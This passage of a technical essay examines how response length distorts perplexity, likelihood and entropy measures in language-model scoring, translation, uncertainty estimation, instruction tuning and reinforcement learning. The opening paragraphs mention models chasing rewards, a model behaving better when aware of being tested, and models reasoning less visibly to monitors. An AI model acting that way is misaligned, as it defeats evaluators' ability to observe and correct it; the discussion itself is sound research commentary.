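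Kaplan replies that loss can be a good measure and still work badly as a limit. Once a low loss becomes a reason to stop, developers have an incentive to report a high one, and 机器之心 lists several ways to raise it without much harm to the finished product. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add training objectives besides next-token prediction, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data uncorrected. None of this requires outright cheating. Customers never see pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm, whereas a developer who wants a worse capability score has to weaken the product or lie about it.

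Averaging makes deliberate manipulation even easier. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Much smaller changes would also work. Raising a model's average loss from 0.69 to 0.74 nats per token on a 1,000-token text takes 50 extra nats in total, which five tokens could supply at 10 extra nats each, with the other 995 predictions unchanged. An auditor would spot this immediately from the surprisal of each token, but not from the average alone. Manheim still thinks that, barring intentional sabotage, perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

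Kaplan's other objection is that if pretraining were capped, developers would put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's supporting evidence comes from four models that entered fine-tuning together. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and Fable 5.2, built on the strongest base model, 2.67. The trend is suggestive, but it rests on only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour in the audit.

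OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes that this is also a risk, but replies that the monitoring models will improve along with the models they monitor. Anthropic would therefore keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability scores after fine-tuning, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

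## Ranking answers by their likelihood: totals favour short answers, averages favour fluent ones

If a model answers the same question a hundred times, its answers differ in length, so total surprisal and average surprisal can rank them differently. The ranking matters because likelihood is the easiest sign of a correct answer to obtain, since the model computes it anyway and nobody has to write an answer key or train a grader. Some developers also train models on average log-likelihood, as a reward or in preference training.

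### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model gives three answers to 17 × 24, which is 408. The first is a bare wrong guess, three tokens long including its end marker, and the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. The second works the problem through correctly in 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. The third takes 400 tokens and gets one digit wrong. That digit has a probability of 0.01, and every other token has a probability of 0.995.

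| Answer | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | 3 | 2.30 | 0.768 | 2.15 |
| Correct working | 200 | 4.04 | 0.0202 | 1.020 |
| Working with a slip | 400 | 6.61 | 0.0165 | 1.017 |

Lower surprisal means higher likelihood, so ranking by total surprisal puts the guess first, ranking by average surprisal puts the slip first, and the correct answer comes second in both rankings.

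The total tends to favour short answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. At 0.98 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 0.018. An extra token lowers the probability only where the model could have continued differently. Responses A and B in the earlier toy case were equally probable under the reference at 1 and 100 tokens, because every token of B after the first was certain. In a worked solution the model could nearly always have continued differently, and many of the alternatives are other wordings of the same solution. If a model puts 90% of its probability on reaching 408 but spreads it evenly over 1,000 wordings, each wording gets 0.0009, so a wrong guess with probability 0.1 ranks above every one of them.

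Averaging over tokens can hide an error in a long answer. A wrong digit that adds 4.6 nats to the total negative log-likelihood raises the average by only about 0.01 in a 400-token answer, compared with 0.92 in a five-token answer. The working that follows from the wrong digit can be as predictable as correct working. An answer that repeats itself may get an even better average, because repeated text is easy to predict.

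The same dilution happens inside single words. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) looks for false statements by comparing how surprising each word is to several models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts a word into more pieces lowers the word's average surprisal, as it does with perplexity on a fixed text, so the method uses the most surprising token in each word instead. In the example above, the maximum would pick out the slip. But a rare, correct name can be just as surprising as an error, and the full method was not very accurate. Its overlap with the passages that people had marked as false was about 0.3 out of 1, roughly what marking every word as false would achieve.

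### Length penalties in machine translation

Developers of translation systems ran into the problem of short outputs years earlier. Their systems search for a translation with a high total probability, usually by beam search, which extends the few best partial translations one token at a time. As Wu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, every step adds a negative log-probability, so an uncorrected search favours short results. In the extreme case, it returns an empty translation. For example, a good 30-token translation with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.0012, so the empty translation scores higher if the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.002 as the first token.

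The simplest correction is to divide the log-probability by the length. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, traces this back to 2013, well before Malinin and Gales made it popular for measuring uncertainty. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes it as the most widely used correction because there is nothing to tune. Google's system used an adjustable version:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{(5+1)^{\alpha}}{(5+T)^{\alpha}}$$

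With $\alpha = 0$ this is the total, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is close to a multiple of the average. The length correction and a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated together raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4. Both corrections helped less after Google refined its models with reinforcement learning, an early sign that the right correction can depend on fine-tuning.

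Another correction adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for every word, so the score is $\ln p(y \mid x) + \gamma T$. Murray and Chiang (2018) point out in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* that a system can compute this score on partial translations, so it is easy to use during the search.

Either correction can rank the correct answer first in the multiplication example, with any $\alpha$ from 0.18 to 0.72 or a reward of 0.009 to 0.012 per token. But finding those ranges required knowing which answer was correct, and another question would have different ranges. In translation, the length of the source sentence indicates how long the translation should be, so one variant described in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* applies the word reward only up to a length estimated from the source. A mathematics problem doesn't indicate how long its solution should be.

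A more thorough search doesn't solve the problem either. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that very large beams, which keep many more partial translations, produced worse translations than moderate ones. Earlier work had found the same even with a length penalty. A larger beam usually gets closer to the model's most probable translation, so the model's probabilities seem to be at fault. Murray and Chiang also call the preference for brevity a modelling problem, and trace it to the requirement that next-token probabilities sum to 1 at every step.

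### Likelihood and correctness on mathematics problems

A language model assigns probabilities to its answers just as a translation system does to its translations, but the user cares whether the answer is right. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested how well likelihood identifies correct answers without a trained grader. The test used the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on MATH500, 500 competition-style problems whose final answers a program can check. Each version generated 100 candidate solutions per problem and scored its own.

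One score, which the paper calls the power score, was total probability raised to the fourth power. Another was the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A third, self-verification, did not depend on the likelihood of the solution. It showed the model its own solution, asked for a verdict, and compared the probabilities of a tick and a cross. In one variant, a written countdown from 50 to 1 came before the verdict.

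Cheng and colleagues distinguish two uses of such scores. To choose the best of several answers to one question, a score only has to order those answers correctly. To decide which questions a model should decline, the scores must also be comparable across questions, because one threshold has to work for all of them. Suppose a correct answer to an easy question has a total surprisal of 5 nats and a wrong one has 10, while the correct and wrong answers to a hard question have 60 and 80. The total orders both pairs correctly, but the wrong answer to the easy question looks far more reliable than the correct answer to the hard one.

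For comparing answers to the same question, self-verification was the best score on nearly every measure. Total probability was competitive on the chat model but poor on the base model. Perplexity gave a weak signal on the base model and almost none on the chat model.

To make comparisons across questions, the team pooled all 50,000 candidates from each model and computed the Spearman correlation between score and correctness. This correlation depends only on the order of the scores, which raising total probability to the fourth power doesn't change, so the power score gives the same results as total probability. The team then repeated the calculation on harder questions, those for which fewer than 90%, 80% or 50% of the candidates were correct.

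| Correlation with correctness | All questions | Under 90% | Under 80% | Under 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, total probability | .493 | .301 | .236 | .154 |
| Chat, inverse perplexity | −.148 | −.119 | −.042 | −.012 |
| Chat, self-verification with countdown | .472 | .323 | .280 | .217 |
| Base, total probability | .338 | .305 | .247 | .111 |
| Base, inverse perplexity | .252 | .250 | .239 | .123 |
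| Base, self-verification with countdown | .510 | .497 | .443 | .275 |

On the chat model, total probability has the highest correlation of the three over all questions, at .493, but this falls to .236 and then .154 as the easy questions are removed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the high figure came from easy questions, which the model answers confidently and usually correctly, and that without those questions total probability mostly favours short answers. The correlation for perplexity has the wrong sign, since chat answers with more predictable tokens were slightly more likely to be wrong. They attribute this to fluent, confident-sounding errors.

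Length plausibly explains part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it. Self-verification has no length term, and its correlation on the chat model also fell, from .472 to .217. Removing easy questions leaves less variation in correctness for any score to predict. Total probability lost 69% of its correlation and self-verification lost 54%, so length bias may explain the difference between the two losses, but probably not much more. The calculation doesn't hold length fixed, which would be the direct test.

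The change of sign between the base and chat models is more striking, but it comes from one pair of small models that generated their answers in different ways. The chat model wrote up to 2,048 tokens after a reasoning trace that the team had cut off at 2,048 tokens, while the base model wrote up to 4,096 tokens directly. Either instruction tuning or the difference in format may have caused the reversal. Length limits could also have contributed, because a solution that reaches the limit before giving its final answer counts as wrong, and if it was repeating itself, its perplexity will be very low.

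How well a score works also depends on how it is used. When the team weighted each candidate's vote on the final answer by its power score, the base model's accuracy collapsed. The multiplication example shows how this can happen. Raising total probabilities to the fourth power gives the wrong guess about a thousand times the weight of the correct solution, so one guess could outvote hundreds of correct solutions. But the same score helped in a sampler that repeatedly rewrites the end of a solution and compares the new version with the old. The base model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 54.0%, compared with 55.2% for self-verification and 49.8% for perplexity.

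### Length as a sign of difficulty

A preference for short answers has some merit in mathematics, where short answers are more often right. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions per problem from two small reasoning models. On the MATH benchmark, from which MATH500 comes, correct solutions averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 6,000. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since responses were shortest on problems that a model always solved and longest on those it never solved.

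Some of the relationship between length and accuracy remains among answers to the same problem. Su and colleagues ranked each problem's ten solutions by length and found that accuracy on MATH peaked at the shortest for one model and the second shortest for the other. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, one model's accuracy peaked at the fourth shortest, so very short solutions can also be worse. Some of total probability's success therefore comes from length alone, particularly across problems. Dividing by length removes this useful information along with the unfair penalty on long answers.

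Dividing by length can even reverse the bias, as Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) show in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They measured how uncertainty scores changed with response length in translation, summarisation and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using up to three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Total surprisal rose with length on every task, while average surprisal and average token entropy fell. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the slopes on normalised scales were 0.418 for total surprisal, −0.109 for average surprisal and −0.098 for average entropy. Accuracy also fell, with a slope of −0.277, so by either average the model looked more certain on longer answers even though they were more often wrong. The same pattern in a chat model would push the correlation between inverse perplexity and correctness below zero, as happened in *Score × Decoder*.

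Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts a response's uncertainty score from its length, then subtracting the prediction. A response counts as uncertain only if its score is high for its length. In translation, quality hardly depends on length, so no further correction is needed. Where quality does vary with length, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add back the part of the trend that reflects quality.

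They rate each uncertainty measure by how much average quality improves as the most uncertain outputs are discarded, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, the correction raised the rating of average surprisal from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. The rating of average entropy rose to 0.40 for both. Total surprisal's rating rose only from 0.32 to 0.33 for Llama and did not change for Gemma, presumably because its penalty for length already matched the difficulty of the problems. Total surprisal gained much more in translation, where length is a poor guide to quality. On Finnish to English, its rating for Llama rose from 0.19 to 0.47 by one quality metric.

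The second line restores the link between length and accuracy, so the corrected score uses length itself as evidence that an answer is wrong. Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from this and not from a cleaner measure of the model's uncertainty. A straight line may also fit poorly where the relationship bends, as it did in the solutions that Su and colleagues ranked by length.

### Graders that also prefer short answers

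All these comparisons assume that the grader marks answers correctly. In mathematics, a program can compare final answers, but many studies have graded free-form answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how length can distort the results.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference answer is "William Shakespeare". A model replies, "Hamlet is a tragedy by the playwright William Shakespeare." The reply contains both reference words, but also seven others. Its ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap score, is 0.36, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the grader marks a correct answer as wrong. The bare reply "Shakespeare" scores 0.67 and passes. Total surprisal also tends to be higher for the longer reply, so it appears to have detected an error when both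 it and the grader have only penalised length.

Grading errors do less harm when they are independent of the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues prove that such errors pull every method's measured performance towards chance but, unless the grader is very bad, don't change the expected ranking of methods. If the errors and the score both depend on length, the ranking can change, and collecting more data will not fix it.

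The team tested eight uncertainty methods with four models, four question-answering datasets and seven graders. Response length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when other language models judged the answers. Those judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. Some published evidence that total probability is a good uncertainty score may therefore be due to the choice of grader.

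This criticism doesn't apply to *Score × Decoder* or to the GSM8K results, which compare final answers. But it shows that length can matter in very short responses, since the models had instructions to answer in one brief sentence.

### Why length normalisation made no difference in UMPIRE

In one test, by contrast, dividing by length hardly mattered. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how uncertain a model is about a question that may include images, audio or video. It samples several answers and sums two terms. The first measures how widely the answers differ in meaning, using the model's internal representations. The second is the average of $1 - p$ over the sampled answers, where $p$ is the total probability of an answer. The length-normalised version replaces $p$ with $p^{1/T}$.

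The raw and normalised versions differed by at most 0.010 in AUROC on five sets of questions about images. AUROC is the chance that a wrongly answered question gets a higher uncertainty score than a correctly answered one. The raw version scored higher on three sets and the normalised version on two.

| AUROC | VQAv2 | AdVQA | OKVQA | MathVista | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.882 | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
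| Length-normalised | 0.875 | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.825 | 0.792 |

Lau and colleagues also tested plain total probability and plain perplexity on single answers, with no term for meaning. On the four datasets with figures for both, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.012. This is evidence against the possible explanation that the term for meaning outweighs the other term and hides any effect of length on it. Averaging over several samples isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Vashurin and colleagues found that total surprisal still rose steeply with length when they averaged it over sampled translations.

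The most likely explanation is that the answers were short and similar in length, since many questions about images need only a word or a number. At equal lengths, totals and averages rank answers in the same order, just as they rank models in the same order on a fixed text. Mathematics solutions can differ by thousands of tokens, and their length is also related to the problem's difficulty. The brief sentences that Santilli and colleagues studied fall between these two cases, and much of the apparent advantage of one score over another in that study came from the grader. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

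Lau and colleagues themselves recommend length normalisation for long answers, but for a different reason. UMPIRE uses the probability itself, not its logarithm. Responses in their test of long visual reasoning averaged 1,740 tokens. At that length, an average surprisal of 0.05 nats per token gives a total of 87 nats and a probability of about $10^{-38}$. The term $1 - p$ is then practically 1 for every response and is therefore no use for telling them apart. The normalised version beat the other methods on both long-answer datasets, with AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.740, but the published comparison doesn't include the unnormalised version. A fairer test of length bias would compare total and average log-probability on those long answers, since a logarithm keeps differences that are lost in $1 - p$.

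## Output entropy before and after instruction tuning: three averages, different verdicts

Likelihood ranks single answers, whereas entropy describes the whole range of answers a model might give. Researchers have often used entropy to argue that instruction tuning narrows that range. Instruction tuning trains a base model on example instructions and good responses, and developers usually follow it with training on people's preferences. Most of these arguments use entropy per token, but tuning also changes the number of tokens in a response.

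In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), a different team from the one behind *Score × Decoder*, tried to account for response length. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story generation. For each task, they sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts from every model, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They found that tuning lowers entropy per token but sometimes raises total entropy, and concluded that it "reorganizes" uncertainty into more informative text. Their measurements are useful but support a much weaker conclusion.

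### One sum and three ways to average it

For each sampled response, all three measures start from the sum of the token entropies at every position, including the one where the end marker appears.

- Canopy Entropy averages this sum over responses and prompts, so it is a response total.
- Generation Perplexity is the exponential of the pooled average, so every token counts equally. It differs from the "generative perplexity" of diffusion models, for which a second model scores the text.
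- The Branching Factor is the exponential of the per-response average, so every response counts equally. Cheng and colleagues take it from Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), who introduced the name in *LLM Probability Concentration* and read it as the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the averages with an imagined model that writes two kinds of essay equally often. Short essays have 2 words, each picked from 100 equally likely options, and long essays have 10 words, each picked from 2. The Branching Factor is about 14, but Generation Perplexity is only about 4 because most words belong to long essays. Canopy Entropy is 8.76 nats, equivalent to 6,400 equally likely essays.

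Canopy Entropy is the same thing as sequence entropy, averaged over prompts. To prove this, imagine that every response continues forever after its end marker, with nothing but more end markers. The padding adds no information, so the endless sequence has the same entropy as the response together with its length. The chain rule splits that entropy into expected token entropies, one for each position. After the first end marker the next token is certain and contributes zero, so the sum effectively stops where the response does. With $T$ for the length, $Y$ for the response and $X$ for the prompt,

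$$\text{Canopy Entropy} = H(T, Y \mid X) = H(T \mid X) + H(Y \mid T, X)$$

where the last two terms are the length and content parts of sequence entropy.

The paper's formal definition of the Branching Factor uses only the content term, but its estimator also includes uncertainty about length. In the earlier toy case, the reference model produces either an empty reply or one fixed 100-token reply with equal probability. For that model, the definition gives exactly 1 and the estimator gives 1.42. The difference should be small for responses that contain hundreds of nats of information.

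### Longer stories outweigh the fall per token

Both averages fell in all 12 comparisons (three models on four tasks). Total entropy fell in ten of them, by 27% to 97%. The two exceptions were in story generation.

| Stories | Total entropy (nats) | Generation Perplexity | Branching Factor | Implied mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 445 | 3.57 | 4.03 | 350 |
| Qwen, tuned | 454 | 2.28 | 2.11 | 550 |
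| Llama, base | 1,320 | 7.40 | 8.24 | 660 |
| Llama, tuned | 471 | 2.93 | 3.07 | 440 |
| Gemma, base | 692 | 7.98 | 8.68 | 330 |
| Gemma, tuned | 892 | 2.22 | 2.16 | 1,120 |

Dividing total entropy by entropy per token (the logarithm of Generation Perplexity) gives the mean story length in tokens. Gemma's base version had 692 nats per story and 2.08 nats per token, so its stories averaged about 330 tokens. The tuned version had 892 nats per story and 0.80 nats per token, so its stories averaged about 1,120 tokens. Entropy per token fell by 62%, but the stories became 3.4 times as long, so total entropy rose by 29%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

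Qwen's stories also became longer, by just enough to offset the fall in entropy per token. Its total entropy rose by 1.9%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is no measurable change. Llama's stories became shorter, and all three measures fell.

A longer sequence can have higher total entropy even if the outcome is no more varied. Ekroot and Cover (1991), in *The Entropy of a Randomly Stopped Sequence*, worked out the simplest case, in which every symbol is drawn independently from the same distribution. Total entropy is then the expected length times the entropy per symbol, plus any randomness in the stopping point that the symbols don't determine. One of their examples is a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets a dollar at a time with a 49% chance of winning, and plays until broke. The gambler is certain to go broke, but the record of wins and losses has an entropy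 of about 50 bits, because the average game lasts 50 bets. If the chance of winning were 40%, each bet would be only 3% less uncertain, but the average game would last 5 bets and the record would have an entropy of 4.9 bits.

Exponentiating also changes how large the effects appear. The 62% fall in entropy per token for Gemma's stories becomes a 72% fall in Generation Perplexity. For Qwen on mathematics, a fall of about 22% becomes a 4% fall, because the base model's Generation Perplexity was only 1.23 and the measure cannot go below 1. The order of tasks can change too. Gemma's Generation Perplexity fell less on code (60%) than on stories (72%), but its entropy per token fell more on code (96%) than on stories (62%). Cheng and colleagues are right that tuning affects some tasks far more than others, but their percentages don't reliably show which ones.

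They also say that tuned models generally write longer responses. Dividing the totals in the same way, however, shows that mean length clearly rose in only five of the 12 comparisons. Both may be true, since a few base-model responses of thousands of tokens can raise the mean without affecting the typical length.

### The cap, the truncation and the prompts

The 4,000-token limit cannot explain the rise for Gemma's stories. It cut off 0.66% of the base model's stories and none of the tuned model's, so the base total is too low. But the missing ends of those stories would have to average about 30,000 nats each to close the 200-nat gap, which is about 15,000 more tokens per story at the base model's usual entropy per token. Across all models and tasks, the limit affected at most 4.32% of responses.

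Truncating the vocabulary matters much more. In the main experiment, the models could sample only from the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and the entropies cover only those tokens. Base models spread more probability over unlikely tokens, so this restriction lowers their entropy more. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 tokens, Gemma's base total for stories rose from 692 to 878 nats, but its tuned total rose only from 892 to 917. The increase from tuning therefore shrank from 29% to 4.4%, with a standard error of 6.8 points. Qwen's total, which had stayed flat with tuning, now fell by 25%. The rise in total entropy thus mostly disappears when the models are no longer restricted to their top 100 tokens.

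With 5,000 tokens, the three measures also differ sharply for Llama on mathematics. Tuning lowered the Branching Factor by 82%, total entropy by 58% and Generation Perplexity by 36%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points on the last figure. Most tuned solutions must have had very low entropy, while a few long ones had a great deal, probably because the model occasionally sampled a very improbable token and then rambled. Those long responses get most of the weight in the pooled average but barely affect the Branching Factor.

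Base and tuned models also often treated the same prompt as different tasks, so some of the measured change in entropy comes from the change of task. One prompt asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked pre-medical student. Llama's base version treated it as text to continue, wrote "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" and stopped. In sentence completion, tuned models sometimes commented on the unfinished sentence or asked what the user wanted instead of completing it.

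Giving the models five worked examples made the task clearer but changed the response lengths again. Total entropy then fell after tuning in all 12 comparisons, including by 46% for Gemma's stories. The example answers were short, which led the tuned models to write much shorter stories. Base models often finished an answer and went on to generate further questions and answers. On mathematics, Gemma's base version had a total entropy of 2,560 nats, at an implied mean length of about 1,900 tokens, compared with 17 nats for the tuned version. This 99% fall is partly due to the tuned model stopping after its answer.

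### Entropy by token position

Cheng and colleagues also plot average entropy per token against position in the response. At each position they include only the responses that haven't ended, because a finished response has no next token to predict. Counting finished responses as zero would show how much each position adds to the total entropy, but a low average could then mean either that the model's next-token entropy is low or that most responses have already ended.

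However, the late part of the curve includes only long responses, which may have been unusual from the start. Suppose 90 responses last 50 tokens at 1 nat per token, and 10 last 500 tokens at 2 nats per token. The average is 1.1 nats over the first 50 positions and 2 nats after that, although no response became less predictable. If the long responses were instead repetitive and had lower entropy than the short ones, the curve would fall even though no response became more predictable. Averaging over the same long responses at every position would avoid this.

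The curves in the paper are also running averages, so each point averages the entropy of all tokens up to that position. High entropy in the first tokens keeps the average high for a long time, and the curve then drifts down even if later entropy is constant. By this measure, the base models' entropy declines along the response, while the tuned models' entropy stays more stable.

Yang and colleagues measured the Branching Factor in windows of five tokens, which shows local changes better. They sampled 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1, with a top-p threshold of 0.9. Base models usually had a Branching Factor two to five times that of tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where the Branching Factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. It usually fell in both kinds of model as responses went on.

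To find out why the Branching Factor fell, the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's own response with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue. The Branching Factor jumped, then declined again, in both base and tuned models. Because only the source of the preceding text changed, this is better evidence than a curve averaged over responses that have not yet ended. Models, tuned or not, seem to become more predictable as they build on their own text. Tuning lowers the initial Branching Factor and makes its early decline steeper.

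Another experiment suggests that much of the effect of tuning comes from a few early words. Yang and colleagues had a large base model, Llama-3-70B, write responses, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a small tuned model supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the response, and they lowered the base model's Branching Factor. The base model apparently already had low-entropy ways of continuing from an opening such as "Sure", but rarely produced such an opening itself.

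### The correlation between length and entropy

The main evidence for "reorganizes" is the correlation between a response's length and its average entropy per token. Cheng and colleagues calculated it across 100 responses to each prompt, then averaged the results over prompts. A negative value means longer responses tend to be more predictable per token. Tuning raised the correlation in 11 of 12 comparisons, including from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen on code and from −0.17 to −0.015 for Gemma on stories. The exception was Llama on sentence completion, where the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The team interprets the higher correlations as a sign that long responses from tuned models stay informative, while those from base models become redundant.

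Part of the shift may come from the openings of responses. The correlation is between length and a per-token average, which is itself divided by length. Suppose each token carries 1 nat and the opening of every response adds 10 more. A 50-token response then averages 1.2 nats per token and a 500-token response averages 1.02, so the longer response looks more redundant although its later tokens are just as uncertain. If tuning removes the extra uncertainty in the opening and lowers every token to 0.3 nats, both responses average 0.3. The negative correlation disappears, even though the long response now carries less information at every position. Yang and colleagues found that the lost entropy was concentrated at the beginning of responses.

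This cannot explain clearly positive correlations, such as 0.61 for Qwen's code. But a positive correlation doesn't necessarily mean the writing is informative either. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemma's base version had correlations of 0.51 on mathematics and 0.58 on code, both higher than the tuned version's. Its long responses were probably those where it went on to invent new questions, which are hard to predict but not useful. Similarly, when the tuned Llama could sample from 5,000 tokens instead of 100, its correlation on mathematics rose from 0.38 to 0.69, most likely because of the same few rambling solutions that raised its Generation Perplexity.

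The shift is fairly robust. It appears in 11 of 12 comparisons with the larger vocabulary and in 9 of 12 with worked examples, and rank correlations in the main experiment rise in all 12. Tuning does seem to change how entropy is distributed between short and long responses, but token probabilities alone can't establish whether the entropy in the long responses is desirable.

### More words or more varied stories

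A rise of 200 nats in total entropy multiplies the effective number of responses by about $10^{87}$. These responses differ in their tokens, but most of them may tell much the same story. A choice among 150 equally likely plots adds only 5 nats, less than 1% of the total for Gemma's tuned stories. A model could therefore lose nearly all its variety in plot and still gain total entropy by writing longer stories.

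Cheng and colleagues address this by measuring semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of responses to a prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a response's meaning. They then regress this diversity on entropy per token, adjusting for task, prompt, model family and length. When entropy rises by one standard deviation, the log-odds of diversity rise by 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for tuned ones. They conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty into different meanings almost three times as efficiently as base models.

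The word "efficiently" is misleading, because at average entropy the tuned models' diversity is 0.325 lower than the base models' on the same scale. If we ignore the regression's length terms, the tuned models' steeper line rises above the base line only at a quarter of a standard deviation above average entropy. Judging by their Branching Factors, tuned models usually fall below that point, where they produce less varied content than the regression predicts for a base model with the same entropy. The steep slope mainly means that they lose diversity quickly as entropy falls.

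The slopes may also differ partly because the tuned and base models lie on different parts of a single curve, which is steep at low entropy, where the tuned models are, and flatter at high entropy, where the base models are. A little extra uncertainty can change the content of responses a lot when they are nearly identical, but it adds little once they already differ widely. The ratio between the slopes also depends on the method. It was 1.7 when a language model judged which responses were similar, and 5.2 with worked examples in the prompt.

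Studies that measure content directly find that tuned models write much less varied stories. For *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 write stories that began "Once upon a time". They used a language model to label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, then computed the entropy of the labels. A long story gets the same number of labels as a short one, so length cannot inflate this measure as it does total entropy. Label entropy was much lower for the tuned models than for their base versions. Variety increased with model size among the base models but generally decreased with size among the tuned ones. Asking a tuned model for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

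Post-training can make a model's responses more varied in wording but less varied in content. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each creative-writing prompt. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings, which reflects differences in content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The 16 base stories were as varied as 6.9 completely dissimilar ones, and the tuned stories as varied as about 2.6. The tuned stories still contradicted one another in their details, so the model was not just retelling a single plot.

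Length also affects these figures. As Cheng and colleagues point out, an embedding compresses long and short texts into the same number of values, which can make long texts look more alike. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) notes that most diversity measures favour short outputs, though one that researchers use for stories favours long ones. To correct for this, it ranks each response's diversity only against responses of the same length. The attribute labels are less affected by length and agree with the embeddings, but they come from different models and prompts, so they don't prove that Gemma's longer stories had less varied plots.

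### Where the narrowing happens

The drop comes from more than one stage of tuning. Yang and colleagues tracked the Branching Factor on stories through two stages of training for OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the same family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3%, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, accounted for 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 14.9% and preference training for 25.6%.

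The choice of training examples may explain some of this variation. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same kinds of methods on different data. The reasoning version learned from solutions written by only two other models, and lost 62% of its semantic diversity in supervised fine-tuning, averaged over 15 tasks. The ordinary assistant version started from that fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from a broader mix of sources. It regained some diversity, finishing supervised fine-tuning 38% below the base model, but then lost another 23% of the base model's diversity in preference training. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%, although reinforcement learning can also lower token entropy.

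Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a real narrowing of good answers. Only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Stories can't be checked for correctness, but a language model judge chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

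## Entropy during reinforcement learning: as a monitor and as a reward

Instruction tuning lowers entropy per token, and reinforcement learning can lower it much further, sometimes almost to zero. Developers therefore plot entropy alongside accuracy during training, because low entropy can mean that the model has stopped trying new solutions. Some researchers also reward low entropy, which lets a model train without anyone checking its answers. Both uses average entropy over tokens, and training changes the number of tokens in a response.

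### Entropy collapse

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs code against tests. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several responses to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, their advantage is about 1.7 and that of the other six is about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of the rest less likely. (GRPO's original loss also divides by response length, which has effects of its own.)

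If all eight responses are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that always writes the same solution therefore cannot find a better one, which is why developers care about entropy.

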